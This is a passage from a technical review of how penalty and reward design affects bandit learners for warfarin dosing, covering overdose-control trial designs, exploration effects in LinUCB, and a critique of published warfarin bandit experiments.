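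Elkan recommends keeping the penalties out of training. The learner estimates the probability of each class, and the designer applies the penalties afterwards, when choosing. A dosing learner could do this even though it sees the result of only one dose per patient. If it trains on the 0/−1 reward, adding 1 to its estimated reward for each dose gives an estimate of the probability that the dose is right. The designer can then apply the penalty table to these three probabilities. A hospital could later change the penalties and recompute every choice without collecting new data. The learner would still have to give each dose to enough patients to estimate accurately how likely it is to be right.

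When errors carry unequal penalties, the average penalty is the natural replacement for accuracy as the measure of success. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) uses it as the main measure and also reports accuracy. With one image-recognition network and symmetric penalties, both measures ranked three training methods in the same order, with accuracies of 0.784, 0.782 and 0.756 and average penalties of 1.081, 1.095 and 1.219. That agreement is not surprising under symmetric penalties, but the two measures can disagree when penalties are asymmetric, as they do for the 100 patients above, where the medium dose has the lower average penalty and the lower accuracy.

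Average penalties can mislead when they are used to compare different groups. Elkan discusses the cost table that comes with a well-known German credit dataset. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But refusing an applicant leaves the bank's money unchanged whether or not he would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. Subtracting 1 from both entries for good customers corrects the table without changing which option is cheaper, so the original table still leads to the right decisions, but it gives wrong comparisons between different groups of customers. The warfarin table has the same limitation. It scores every correct dose as 0, so it measures only the harm added by wrong doses, and two clinics with the same average penalty may have patients with very different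 outcomes.

### Doses on a continuous scale

Doctors don't have to choose between three classes. Suppose they can give any amount $x$, the patient needs an amount $D$ that nobody knows yet, each milligram of underdose costs $c_u$ and each milligram of overdose costs $c_o$. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing how many people will want one. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, write the cost as

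$$c(x,D) = c_o\,(x-D)_+ + c_u\,(D-x)_+,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ means that negative amounts count as zero.

To find the best dose, consider adding one small extra milligram. Let $F(x)$ be the chance that the patient needs $x$ or less. With that probability the extra milligram is surplus and costs $c_o$. Otherwise it was needed and saves $c_u$. It is worth adding as long as $c_u(1-F(x))$ is greater than $c_o F(x)$, so the doctor should stop at the dose where

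$$F(x) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}.$$

*Quantum Monte Carlo methods for Newsvendor problem with Multiple Unreliable Suppliers* (2024) derives the same formula by setting the slope of the expected cost, $(c_u+c_o)F(x) - c_u$, to zero. The best dose is therefore a quantile of the distribution of needed doses. If underdosing and overdosing are penalised equally per milligram, it is the median. If underdosing is penalised twice as heavily, it is the dose that would be enough for two thirds of such patients.

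Suppose a patient's need is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 50 mg a week. If underdosing and overdosing are penalised equally, the best dose is 35 mg. It rises to 40 mg if underdosing is penalised twice as heavily, and falls to 30 mg if overdosing is. If blood tests then narrow the range to between 33 and 37 mg, the best doses in the same three cases are 35, about 35.7 and about 34.3 mg. An asymmetric penalty therefore works like a safety margin that shrinks as the doctor learns more about the patient, even if the penalty stays the same.

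With linear costs, the best dose is a quantile, which depends on how likely the patient is to need less than the dose, not on how much less. If the patients at the bottom of the range needed 5 mg instead of 20, the two-thirds quantile would still be 40 mg, although that dose would now exceed their need by 35 mg instead of 20. A designer who thinks harm grows faster than the size of the error needs a penalty that does the same, and the best dose is then no longer a simple quantile.

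Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, examines how a penalty determines the best single number to choose. Squared error makes the mean best, absolute error makes the median best, and linear penalties that differ for over- and underprediction make a quantile best. In one simulation, an asset price was usually low with occasional spikes, so its median was less than half its mean. A forecaster who knew the process and predicted the true mean had an average absolute error of 0.97, slightly worse than the 0.96 of a pessimist who predicted 0.05 every day.

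Gneiting's analysis of percentage errors shows that a penalty can be asymmetric without anyone intending it. If a patient has a 60% chance of needing 50 mg and a 40% chance of needing 20 mg, a dose of 50 mg minimises the expected error in milligrams. But a dose of 20 mg minimises the expected error as a percentage of the needed dose, because a 30 mg overdose counts as 150% when the patient needs 20 mg, while a 30 mg underdose counts as only 60% when the patient needs 50 mg. A designer who chose percentages to treat small and large patients alike might therefore create a learner that tends to underdose.

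### Escalation with overdose control

Cancer researchers have used the quantile rule for decades to choose doses in phase I trials, the first tests of a new drug in people. They look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a set proportion of patients, often a third, suffer a side effect serious enough to count against raising the dose (a dose-limiting toxicity). Researchers want a high dose because they assume it will work better against the tumour, but each patient in the trial experiences the effects of the dose she is given during the search.

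Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed a method called escalation with overdose control. It runs as follows.

1. The researchers assume that the chance of toxicity rises with the dose along an S-shaped curve. Two numbers fix the curve: the maximum tolerated dose $\gamma$ and the chance of toxicity at the lowest dose. At the start, they treat every value of each within a set range as equally likely.
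2. The first patient gets the lowest dose. If she has a dose-limiting toxicity, the trial stops.
3. After each result, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities for $\gamma$.
4. The next patient gets the dose that has probability $\alpha$ of being above $\gamma$. The number $\alpha$ is called the feasibility bound.

Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010), in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, give the penalty that this rule minimises:

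$$\ell_\alpha(x,\gamma) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(\gamma - x) & \text{if } x \le \gamma \text{ (underdose)},\\ (1-\alpha)\,(x-\gamma) & \text{if } x > \gamma \text{ (overdose)}.\end{cases}$$

This is the newsvendor cost with $c_u = \alpha$ and $c_o = 1-\alpha$, so the best dose is the $\alpha$-quantile of $\gamma$. The penalty for an overdose is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times the penalty for an underdose of the same size. With $\alpha = 0.25$ the ratio is 3, so an overdose of 50 mg receives the same penalty as an underdose of 150 mg. Babb and colleagues describe the method as reaching the maximum tolerated dose as fast as possible while limiting the predicted share of overdosed patients. In this case, that limit and the penalty give the same dose.

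*Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* (Wheeler, 2016) revisits a trial of the cancer drug 5-fluorouracil that Babb and colleagues described. The trial fixed $\alpha$ at 0.25 and allowed doses from 140 to 425 mg per square metre of body surface area. If the first patient has no toxicity at 140, that gives no information about where $\gamma$ lies in the range, so the second patient gets the dose a quarter of the way up, about 211. With equal penalties, she would have got about 283. In one trial that Wheeler simulated, with the true maximum tolerated dose set at 300, the doses rose in smaller and smaller steps through 243, 261 and 276 as patients went without toxicity, and passed 300 at the eighth patient. The 25% is the model's probability that a dose exceeds $\gamma$, given the results so far, so the dose can still rise too high if the early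 patients happen by chance to have no toxicity.

The value 0.25 is common, but it does not always mean a 3-to-1 penalty. In a related design, the Bayesian logistic regression model, 0.25 is only a cap on the probability of overdosing, and underdosing carries no penalty (Zhang, Chiang and Wang, 2021, *Improving the Performance of Bayesian Logistic Regression Model with Overdose Control*). *Optimization of EWOC principle in BLRM design for phase 1 oncology trials* (Guo, Kent and colleagues, 2024) calls 0.25 the routine value in that design and recommends 0.3 to 0.4 instead.

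Some trials change $\alpha$ as they go. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial of the drug R115777 that began with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and raised it in small steps to 0.5, so the penalty ratio fell from about 2.3 to 1. They argue that a large overdose becomes less likely as the researchers learn more. That reason is incomplete, because a quantile with a fixed $\alpha$ already moves towards the median as uncertainty shrinks. Raising $\alpha$ also penalises overdoses less, although an overdose harms a late patient as much as an early one. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, mention a better argument: if $\alpha$ stays fixed well below 0.5, the trial's final estimate of the maximum tolerated dose may be much higher than any dose a patient received.

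Changing the penalty between patients can also outweigh the evidence from the last patient. In Wheeler's simulated trial, patient 24 received a dose of 260 and had a serious side effect (a dose-limiting toxicity). With $\alpha$ kept at 0.25, the next dose fell to 252. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.30 at that point, a step no bigger than some real trials have used, would have given the next patient more than 260. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander avoid this by raising $\alpha$ only when the last patient had no dose-limiting toxicity.

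## How penalties change exploration and the speed of learning

Two reward functions can have the same best dose for every patient and still differ in how many patients a learner must treat before it finds that dose. This matters because patients may receive worse doses during the search. A penalty can affect the search by changing how large the rewards are, how far they are from the learner's starting estimates, how noisy they are, and how well a simple model can predict them.

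### Larger rewards make the exploration bonus count for less

Suppose the designer multiplies every reward by $c$. LinUCB's predictions grow by the same factor, because it computes them from the rewards. Its bonus for uncertainty doesn't change, because it computes the bonus only from patients' features. The new score is therefore

$$c\,x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x} \;=\; c\left(x^\top\hat\theta_a + \frac{\alpha}{c}\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}\right).$$

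The factor $c$ in front does not affect which arm scores highest, so the learner makes the same choices it would have made with the original rewards and a bonus multiplier of $\alpha/c$.

For example, suppose the only feature is the constant 1 and $\alpha$ is 1. The learner has given 99 patients a medium dose, 46 of them wrongly, and 3 patients a low dose, all wrongly. Under the 0/−1 reward, medium scores −0.46 + 0.10 = −0.36 and low scores −0.75 + 0.50 = −0.25. The next patient gets a low dose because three patients are too few to rule it out. If the penalty for each wrong dose is 10 instead of 1, medium scores −4.5 and low scores −7.0, so the next patient gets a medium dose. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 would restore the original behaviour.

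*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats how to calibrate the bonus against the estimated reward as the fundamental question for methods of this kind. In the example above, multiplying the penalties by 10 without recalibrating the bonus had the same effect as cutting $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1. In *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026) avoid the problem by computing each arm's bonus from the rewards the arm has already produced, so the bonus grows when the rewards do.

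An asymmetric penalty table scales the penalties for different errors by different factors, so no single change to $\alpha$ undoes its effect. Vats's table lowers the penalty for a one-level error from 1 to 0.75 and raises the penalty for the worst error to 3. The exploration bonus therefore counts for slightly more than under the standard table when the learner is choosing between doses that risk only one-level errors, and for much less when it might give a low dose to a patient who needs a high one.

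### Starting estimates of zero

LinUCB starts with a predicted reward of zero for every dose. If a correct dose earns 0 and a wrong one −1, this prediction rates an untried dose as highly as one that is always correct, whereas if a correct dose earns 1 and a wrong one 0, it rates an untried dose as low as one that is always wrong. The differences in average reward between doses are the same in both cases, but the learner may behave very differently.

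The difference is largest for a greedy learner, which has no bonus and always picks the arm with the highest prediction. Suppose again that it ignores patients' features. With rewards of 1 and 0, the first dose that is correct gets a positive estimate, which later failures shrink but never bring to zero, so the learner gives that dose forever. If it was the low dose, about two thirds of patients get the wrong treatment. With rewards of 0 and −1, a dose falls below the untried ones the first time it is wrong, so the learner eventually tries all three rather than staying with the first one that succeeds. It can still abandon a good dose after several early failures.

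This optimism also depends on the size of the penalties. When the only feature is the constant 1, an arm given to $n$ patients with an average reward of $\bar r$ has the score

$$\frac{n\bar r}{n+1} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+1}} \;=\; \bar r + \frac{|\bar r|}{n+1} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n+1}}$$

when rewards are zero or negative. The middle term comes from the pull towards zero in ridge regression, and it acts as a second bonus. Unlike the ordinary bonus, it grows with the penalties, but it fades faster. With an average reward of −5 and $\alpha$ at 1, it is 2.5 after one patient, against 0.71 for the ordinary bonus. After 99 patients it is 0.05, against 0.10. Larger penalties therefore push the learner to try every arm early and then to explore less. This is awkward for a designer who raised the penalties to keep patients away from a dangerous dose, because until somebody has received that dose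 it looks better than any dose that has ever failed.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found that a small penalty could make exploration more efficient. They simulated an animal searching a 6-by-6 grid for food and looked for the reward that led it to eat the most over its lifetime. Among rewards that depended only on whether the animal had just eaten, the best gave 0.7 after a meal and −0.005 at every other step. A reward of 0 between meals would have expressed the same goal, but the slight penalty encouraged the animal to try new actions, because their estimated values started within 0.001 of zero and so looked better than those of actions that had already been penalised.

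Language models show a similar effect when they act as bandit learners, though probably for another reason. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, or of −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between arms are the same in both sets, but the models explored much more when rewards were negative. To separate the sign of a reward from its size, the researchers also forced a model's first choice, set its reward to a value between −2 and 2, and recorded whether the model then switched. They suggest that a model's response to a reward depends on how the reward compares with the scale typical of its training text, in which a negative number usually means that something went wrong.

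### The bake-off: the same losses, shifted by one

The largest test of the offset effect is the bake-off by Bietti and colleagues. They simulated bandit feedback on 525 datasets with one correct answer per case, 5 with several correct answers and 3 with graded costs, and ran each method with different encodings of the same costs. The 0/1 encoding assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer and 1 to a wrong one, while the −1/0 encoding subtracts 1 from both. Rewards have the opposite sign to losses, so the standard warfarin reward of 0 and −1 matches the 0/1 encoding, and a reward of 1 and 0 matches −1/0.

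Bietti and colleagues always measured performance in the original losses, so changing the encoding could not by itself lower the reported loss. For each method, they chose the best settings for each encoding, then counted the datasets on which one encoding was significantly better than the other.

| Method | Wins/losses of −1/0, all datasets | Wins/losses of −1/0, 64 large datasets |
|---|---|---|
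| Greedy | 136 / 42 | 19 / 12 |
| RegCB-optimistic | 60 / 47 | 10 / 18 |
| Cover-NU | 76 / 46 | 14 / 20 |
| Greedy bagging | 77 / 27 | 15 / 11 |
| ε-greedy | 99 / 27 | 14 / 5 |

RegCB-optimistic is a confidence-based method that includes LinUCB as a special case. Cover-NU trains a set of policies to disagree, greedy bagging trains several policies on resampled data, and ε-greedy sometimes picks an action at random. On the large datasets, which have more than 10,000 examples each, the advantage of −1/0 reversed for RegCB-optimistic and Cover-NU.

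Greedy did better with −1/0, the pessimistic encoding, on more than three times as many datasets as it did worse, even though optimistic starting estimates should help it most because it has no other way of exploring on purpose. Bietti and colleagues attribute this to the learner often being wrong at first, which makes a starting estimate that means "wrong" close to the truth. Under −1/0 most early losses are also 0, which reduces noise in methods that divide each loss by the probability of the chosen action. Dividing turns a loss of 1 on an action chosen 2% of the time into 50, but leaves a loss of 0 unchanged. With more data the learner is usually right, so 0/1 produces more zeros, which fits the reversal on large datasets.

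The make-up of the collection probably matters too, because 404 of the 525 single-answer datasets have only two actions and 364 have at most 1,000 examples. A learner therefore often has little to discover and little time to benefit from it. Warfarin dosing, with three arms and about 5,500 patients, falls between the typical dataset and the large ones.

The encoding also affects which algorithm looks best. In a comparison on 330 datasets with most settings fixed in advance, RegCB-optimistic had 7 more wins than losses against Greedy under the −1/0 encoding, and 64 more under 0/1. Researchers who test only one encoding could mistake an effect of the offset for a difference between algorithms.

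Pessimistic starting estimates harmed Greedy on some problems. Bietti and colleagues tried adding a single baseline number, shared by all actions and updated separately, so that the learner could quickly find the general level of the losses. When each method could use this baseline wherever it helped, Greedy's record against Cover-NU under −1/0 improved from 44 wins and 34 losses to 60 wins and 15 losses.

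With graded costs, which are closer to a penalty table, the encoding made less difference. Shifting the costs did not improve results on a set of news articles where the cost depended on how far the chosen topic was from a correct one. On two sets of search results, Greedy's average cost fell slightly, from 0.798 to 0.791 and from 0.593 to 0.589.

### Rare penalties and noise

The number of patients needed to tell two doses apart depends on how much the reward varies from patient to patient. If each dose goes to $n$ patients and the reward has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the two averages has variance $2\sigma^2/n$. Its typical error equals the true gap $\Delta$ when

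$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With a variance of 0.25 and a gap of 0.05 between two doses, the worse dose still looks better about 16% of the time after 200 patients per dose. Reducing this to 5% takes about 540 patients per dose, roughly 2.7 times as many.

Now suppose 1% of patients on either dose have a severe bleed, unrelated to the rest of the reward, and the designer subtracts 20 for each one. Both averages fall by 0.20, so the gap is still 0.05. But the penalty adds $20^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 3.96$ to the variance, which rises to 4.21. The 200 patients needed per dose rise to about 3,400, and the 540 to about 9,100. The penalty makes learning about 17 times slower without helping the learner choose between these two doses.

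The same ratio appears in a theorem by Gupta and colleagues. Their learner must try every arm a slowly growing number of times, $g(T)$ after $T$ rounds. For two arms with normally distributed rewards, the chance that it keeps losing reward at a steady rate falls roughly like $e^{-g(T)\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. With the figures above, dividing that chance by about 2.7 takes 200 more forced tries of each arm without the bleed penalty and about 3,400 with it. Gupta and colleagues also prove that no method with the same limit on expected regret can improve on this exponent. A rare bleed is far from normally distributed, so the result is only a rough guide to small trials.

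A bigger penalty does not make a bleed appear any sooner. After 100 patients on a dose with a 1% risk, there is a 37% chance that nobody has had a bleed, whether the penalty is 2 or 2,000. Until the first bleed, the dose looks safer than it is, and then its average reward drops abruptly. If the first bleed comes at the 50th patient, a penalty of 20 lowers the average by 0.4, eight times the gap the learner has to detect. With 50 patients on each dose, there is about a 24% chance that the better dose has had at least one bleed and the worse dose none.

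LinUCB does not correct for this, because its bonus ignores how variable the rewards are. In the simplest case, with $\alpha$ at 1, the bonus after 200 patients is 0.07. That is twice the typical error of the average reward without the bleed penalty, but only half the typical error with it. The penalty therefore increases the need for exploration while making the bonus smaller relative to the error.

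Heavy penalties can speed up learning when the risks differ. Suppose two doses are identical except that one causes a bleed in 1% of patients and the other in 2%. To tell them apart, the learner needs about 5,300 patients per dose with a penalty of 1, and about 310 with a penalty of 20. The number never falls below 295, because even with a very large penalty the learner still has to compare two counts of rare events.

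Ordinary penalty tables have a milder version of the same problem. The earlier patient had chances of 55%, 25% and 20% of needing a low, medium or high dose. Under the 0/−1 reward, about 5 such patients per dose are enough for the gap in average reward between the low and medium doses to equal the typical error in estimating it. Under Vats's table, about 28 are needed, because a low dose usually brings little penalty but occasionally brings a penalty of 3.

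### When a simple model fits one reward better

When LinUCB's assumption of weighted sums is false, two rewards with the same best doses can lead the learner to different choices.

Suppose three types of patient are equally common, and a single feature equals −1, 0 or 1 for patients who need a low, medium or high dose, respectively. For each dose, we fit a straight line to the rewards of all three types. The table below shows the fitted predictions under the standard reward table and under Xiao's, which penalises two-level errors by 2.

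| Dose needed | Standard: low / medium / high | Xiao: low / medium / high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.17 / −0.67 / −1.17 | 0 / −0.67 / −2 |
| Medium | −0.67 / −0.67 / −0.67 | −1 / −0.67 / −1 |
| High | −1.17 / −0.67 / −0.17 | −2 / −0.67 / 0 |

Under the standard reward, the learner's estimates favour no dose for patients who need a medium one, however much data it collects. Under Xiao's reward, it learns the right dose for every patient. The low dose earns 0, −1 and −2 as need rises, which a straight line fits exactly, whereas no straight line exactly fits the standard rewards of 0, −1 and −1. Vats's table also leads to the right dose for all three types of patient. Some of the slight fall in wrong doses that Vats found could come from this rather than from better exploration, since the change in rewards would help even a learner that never had to explore.

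Grading the penalties can also make the fit worse. Suppose there are only two doses, and patients with feature values of 0 and 1 need the low one while those with a value of 2 need the high one. If the penalty is 1 for every error, the fitted lines lead to the correct dose for everyone. If the penalty for giving a high-need patient the low dose is 3, the low-dose line has to tilt steeply to fit those patients. For patients with a value of 1, it then predicts a reward of −1, while the high-dose line predicts −0.67. These patients therefore get the high dose, even though their feature value fully determines that they need the low one.

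### Choosing a reward to suit the learner

That a limited learner may do better on a reward other than the true objective is the main claim of Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They treat the training reward as a setting to tune, like $\alpha$. The optimal reward is

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big],$$

where $h_r$ is the record of what the learner does when it trains on $r$, and $F$ scores that record by the designer's goal. If the candidates include the true objective, the best candidate can't do worse than it. The interesting claim is that it often does better, because the learner has limited foresight, an inadequate model or too little time. For an unlimited learner, Sorg and colleagues conjecture that there is nothing to gain.

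They tested this in five simulated tasks. In one, a bird had to find worms at the ends of three corridors but could see a worm only when standing on it. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 it ate by moving at random, because its model of the world had no way to represent where it had already looked. An extra reward for actions it had not taken recently raised its rate to 0.0745. An agent that could keep track of where it had searched reached 0.115.

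Another experiment varied how many steps ahead the bird could plan. The extra reward helped at intermediate depths but made no difference once the bird could plan 8 steps ahead, which was enough to find every worm. In the experiment closest to LinUCB, a learner with a simplified value function had to swing up a two-jointed arm in as few steps as possible. An extra reward for the height of the arm's tip helped at every level of detail in the value function except the coarsest.

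A one-step dosing problem needs no planning, so a different reward could only help the learner compensate for a poor model or too few patients. The argument supports whichever reward gives the best results on the true objective, which need not be one with asymmetric penalties, and finding that reward requires a way to measure those results. Singh and colleagues evaluated 54,000 reward functions by simulation. Researchers could do something similar with the warfarin records, because they show every patient's correct dose, but a clinic could not test thousands of versions on its patients. The method in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) avoids a search in advance by adjusting the reward gradually from the agent's own experience.

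### Using shaping only to direct exploration

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and use prior knowledge only to decide what is worth exploring. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) analyses such a method for longer tasks. The designer supplies a rough estimate $\tilde V(s)$ of the reward obtainable from each state, and a factor $\beta$ large enough that $\beta\tilde V(s)$ is never below the true optimum. The learner uses the estimate to scale its exploration bonuses, so they are smaller where little reward is available, and caps its value estimates at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. It still learns about the original reward, and the designer's estimate has less influence as evidence accumulates.

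The cap reduces exploration by ruling out whole regions of the state space. If even the most optimistic estimate for an action is worse than the best alternative, the learner soon stops taking that action and no longer visits states it could reach only that way. In the regret bound, only the remaining states contribute to the term that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the excluded states add a term that grows logarithmically.

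Experiments in simulated mazes supported this. The saving was largest when the learner started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on the left, because the estimates let it ignore the right half. The saving was smaller when the learner could go only one way. Using the bonuses and the cap together worked best, and the cap alone usually came second. Very inaccurate estimates slowed learning, especially in mazes with few routes to the goal. The researchers made their estimates by distorting the true optimal values, so the estimates were better than most designers could supply.

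The same idea applies to a single dosing decision. Suppose doctors are confident that a high dose is right for at most 10% of patients of a certain kind. Under the 0/−1 reward, the high dose has an expected value of at most −0.9 for these patients, so the learner can cap its score at that value. As long as another dose scores above −0.9, none of these patients receives a high dose merely because it is untried. The reward itself is unchanged and still counts wrong doses. But if the doctors are mistaken and the high dose is right for 60% of these patients, the cap keeps the learner from choosing the best dose. The learner will not discover the error from its own records, because it never gives these patients that dose.

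## What the warfarin experiments found

Xiao and Vats each trained LinUCB on the warfarin records with the standard reward and again with a reshaped one. Both report that the learner did slightly better with the reshaped reward, though Vats's improvement is small enough to be chance. Neither paper counts the two-level errors that the larger penalties were supposed to prevent.

### The two set-ups

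Xiao kept the 4,386 patients whose records contained every input to the consortium's clinical formula. The formula predicts the dose from age, height, weight, race and a few interacting drugs, without genetic information. LinUCB used the same inputs, coded as nine features, and went through the patients in 100 different random orders, starting untrained each time. On average it chose the right dose class for 64.75% of patients, compared with 61.58% for the fixed dose (a difference of about 139 patients) and 65.28% for the clinical formula. That is respectable, because the consortium had already fitted the formula to the same collection of records, while LinUCB's average includes the mistakes it made while learning.

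Vats kept all 5,528 patients with a known dose, filling in missing heights and weights with the average and missing ages with the most common age decade. This version of LinUCB used 26 features, including variants of the VKORC1 gene, and an $\alpha$ of 1. It was run on the patients in 20 random orders. The fixed dose was right for 61.18% of patients and the clinical formula for 64.31%. LinUCB made slightly fewer errors than the formula, a difference clear only on an enlarged plot. The gene variants may explain this, since the formula doesn't use them.

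The choice of algorithm can matter far more than margins of this size. Using the standard reward and 93 features, Bastani and Bayati found that OFUL-LS, a close relative of LinUCB, still did worse than the doctors' fixed dose after 5,000 patients. Their own algorithm, the LASSO Bandit, starts with a few features and adds more as data accumulate. It overtook the fixed dose after about 200 patients.

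### How much the dosing improved

Vats reports a lower fraction of wrong doses with the reshaped reward, but each reward's result lies within the other's 95% confidence interval. If the runs were independent and equally variable, a gap at least this large would appear at least one time in seven even if the reward made no difference. Running both rewards on the same 20 patient orders and comparing them run by run would be a more sensitive test, because an unlucky order would then affect both learners. Every run uses the same 5,528 people, so the intervals reflect only the order of the patients and don't measure how the result would vary in another group.

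One of Vats's other models happens to work as a control. Its feedback after each patient is the correct dose, not just whether the chosen dose was right, and it fits a linear regression to those doses. This extra information lets it clearly beat LinUCB after about 1,000 patients. In the printed algorithm, the model observes the reward but never uses it. The regression and the choice of dose depend only on patients' features and correct doses, so changing the penalties can't change any dose. Yet Vats reports that this model also made slightly fewer errors after reshaping, again with overlapping intervals. Unless the code differed from the printed algorithm, that improvement must be noise from the random orders, which makes the similar improvement in LinUCB less convincing.

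Xiao describes the gain from rewards of 0, −1 and −2 as a "slightly visible improvement" and plots it without giving a number. Adding the patient's sex as a feature also helped a little, as did switching to LinPRUCB, an algorithm that also assigns made-up, deliberately optimistic rewards to the doses it didn't give and gradually reduces their influence. Combining these made-up rewards with the new penalties produced the best of Xiao's learners, mainly because it learned faster over the first 800 patients. But Xiao compared this combination with plain LinUCB, not with LinPRUCB under the old penalties, so it is unclear how much the penalties contributed.

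The gain from the new penalties alone may have little to do with avoiding dangerous doses, even if it is real. Larger penalties make the exploration bonus count for less, and Xiao did only very simple tuning of $\alpha$. Graded penalties can also be easier for a linear model to fit.

### Why regret fell

Vats also reports that reshaping lowered cumulative regret for LinUCB and, by a large amount, for the clinical formula. But the formula's weights are fixed, so each patient's dose was the same under both tables, and its regret fell only because the scoring changed.

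The fixed dose is wrong for 38.8% of patients, always by one level. The penalty for a one-level error is 1 under the standard table and 0.75 under the reshaped one, so the average penalty falls from 0.388 to 0.291 although nobody's dose has changed.

Vats measures regret against the choices of a fitted linear model instead of the right dose, but this doesn't remove the problem. For one patient, let $L$, $M$ and $H$ be the rewards that the linear model predicts for the three doses under the standard table, and let $\hat p_L$ and $\hat p_H$ be the same kind of linear estimate of her chances of needing a low or high dose. Refitting the model to the reshaped rewards gives

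$$\begin{aligned}
L' &= 0.75L - 2.25\,\hat p_H,\\
M' &= 0.75M,\\
H' &= 0.75H - 0.75\,\hat p_L.
\end{aligned}$$

The regret of the medium dose is the amount by which the best prediction exceeds $M$. The new table shrinks any lead that low or high had over medium by a quarter, and the extra penalties shrink it further. The medium dose's regret therefore falls by at least 25% for every patient for whom it was above zero, as long as the estimated chances aren't negative. A straight-line fit can make them slightly negative for some patients.

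The clinical formula is wrong for 35.7% of patients, and some of these errors are two-level errors, which the new table penalises more. But the table penalises one-level errors less. Even if every two-level error carried the largest penalty, 3, the formula's average penalty would still fall unless such errors affected at least about 4% of all patients.

Vats applied the reshaped table to all the models, so LinUCB can be compared fairly with the baselines under that table. A fair comparison of regret before and after reshaping requires scoring both versions of LinUCB with the same table.

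Xiao's table causes less trouble because it still gives a one-level error a penalty of 1, so the average penalty can't fall unless the dosing improves. The average penalty equals the share of wrong doses plus the share of two-level errors, so anyone who knew it and the accuracy could calculate how often the learner was wrong by two levels. Xiao plots accuracy and regret for the reshaped run but gives no numbers for either, and doesn't say which table the regret is based on.

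### The errors the penalties were aimed at

Vats reports regret and the fraction of wrong doses, and Xiao reports regret and accuracy. A learner could do better on these measures while giving low doses to more patients who need high ones, or do worse while giving them to fewer.

Bastani and Bayati, who used only the standard reward, do break down the errors, tabulating the dose each patient needed against the dose the LASSO Bandit gave after 5,000 patients. Multiplying their percentages by the share of patients in each class gives the following shares of all patients.

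| Result | LASSO Bandit | Medium dose for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 64.5% | 54% |
| One level too low | 19.3% | 13% |
| Two levels too low | 0.4% | 0% |
| One level too high | 15.5% | 33% |
| Two levels too high | 0.3% | 0% |

Two-level errors are rare even though the learner's reward did not penalise them more than other errors. At the same rates, about 40 of Vats's 5,528 patients would have a two-level error, and only about 20 of those would get a low dose when they needed a high one. Preventing all 40 would hardly change the fraction of wrong doses, especially because many of these patients would probably get a medium dose instead and still be wrong by one level.

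The clinicians who worried about two-level errors would have to consider them very harmful to prefer the fixed dose on those grounds. If a one-level error costs 1, the LASSO Bandit has the lower average penalty until a two-level error costs roughly 16. (The published percentages are rounded, so this figure is approximate.)

The direction of the one-level errors matters more. The LASSO Bandit overdoses about 16% of patients, compared with 33% under the fixed dose, but underdoses about 20%, compared with 13%. If an underdose is $u$ times as harmful as an overdose, regardless of the size of the error, the fixed dose is the better policy once $u$ exceeds about 2.6.

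Vats considers underdosing the greater danger, but the reshaped table penalises one-level underdoses and one-level overdoses equally, at 0.75 each, and differs only for two-level errors. If we score the LASSO Bandit with that table, one-level errors account for about 94% of the total penalty and two-level underdoses for about 4%. A designer worried about clots would probably do better to start with one-level underdoses, which are about 50 times as common as two-level ones.

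### Two versions of the reshaped table

In Vats's text, the largest penalty is for two-level underdoses, but in the printed table it is for two-level overdoses. Swapping the table's "Required" and "Given" labels would make it match the text, so most likely somebody put them the wrong way round. The entry for overdosing also has no minus sign in a machine-readable copy of the paper, though the conversion may have dropped it.

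The text's version is stricter about low doses, so it moves more patients from low to medium, which prevents some underdoses and causes more overdoses. The printed version is stricter about high doses, which probably has less effect because a learner rarely gives them. The LASSO Bandit gave high doses to about 3% of patients and low doses to about 27%.

If the code were missing the minus sign, the learner would earn 3 for giving a high dose to a patient who needs a low one, and 0 for a correct dose. It would never give a low dose, because a high dose would always have a higher expected reward, and it would choose medium over high only if $p_M > 5p_L + p_H$. Most patients who need a low dose would get a high one, the most dangerous dose for them. Vats's reshaped LinUCB made fewer errors than both baselines, so the code almost certainly used a negative reward for this error. Which of the two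 negative versions it used can't be determined from the reported results, because the fraction of wrong doses counts errors in both directions equally.

The paper's introduction mistakenly links too high a dose to inadequate anticoagulation (too little protection against clots), but the section on reshaping does not repeat the error. The mistake is easy to make because, as Bastani and Bayati explain, a patient who needs a high dose risks inadequate anticoagulation if she starts on a medium dose.

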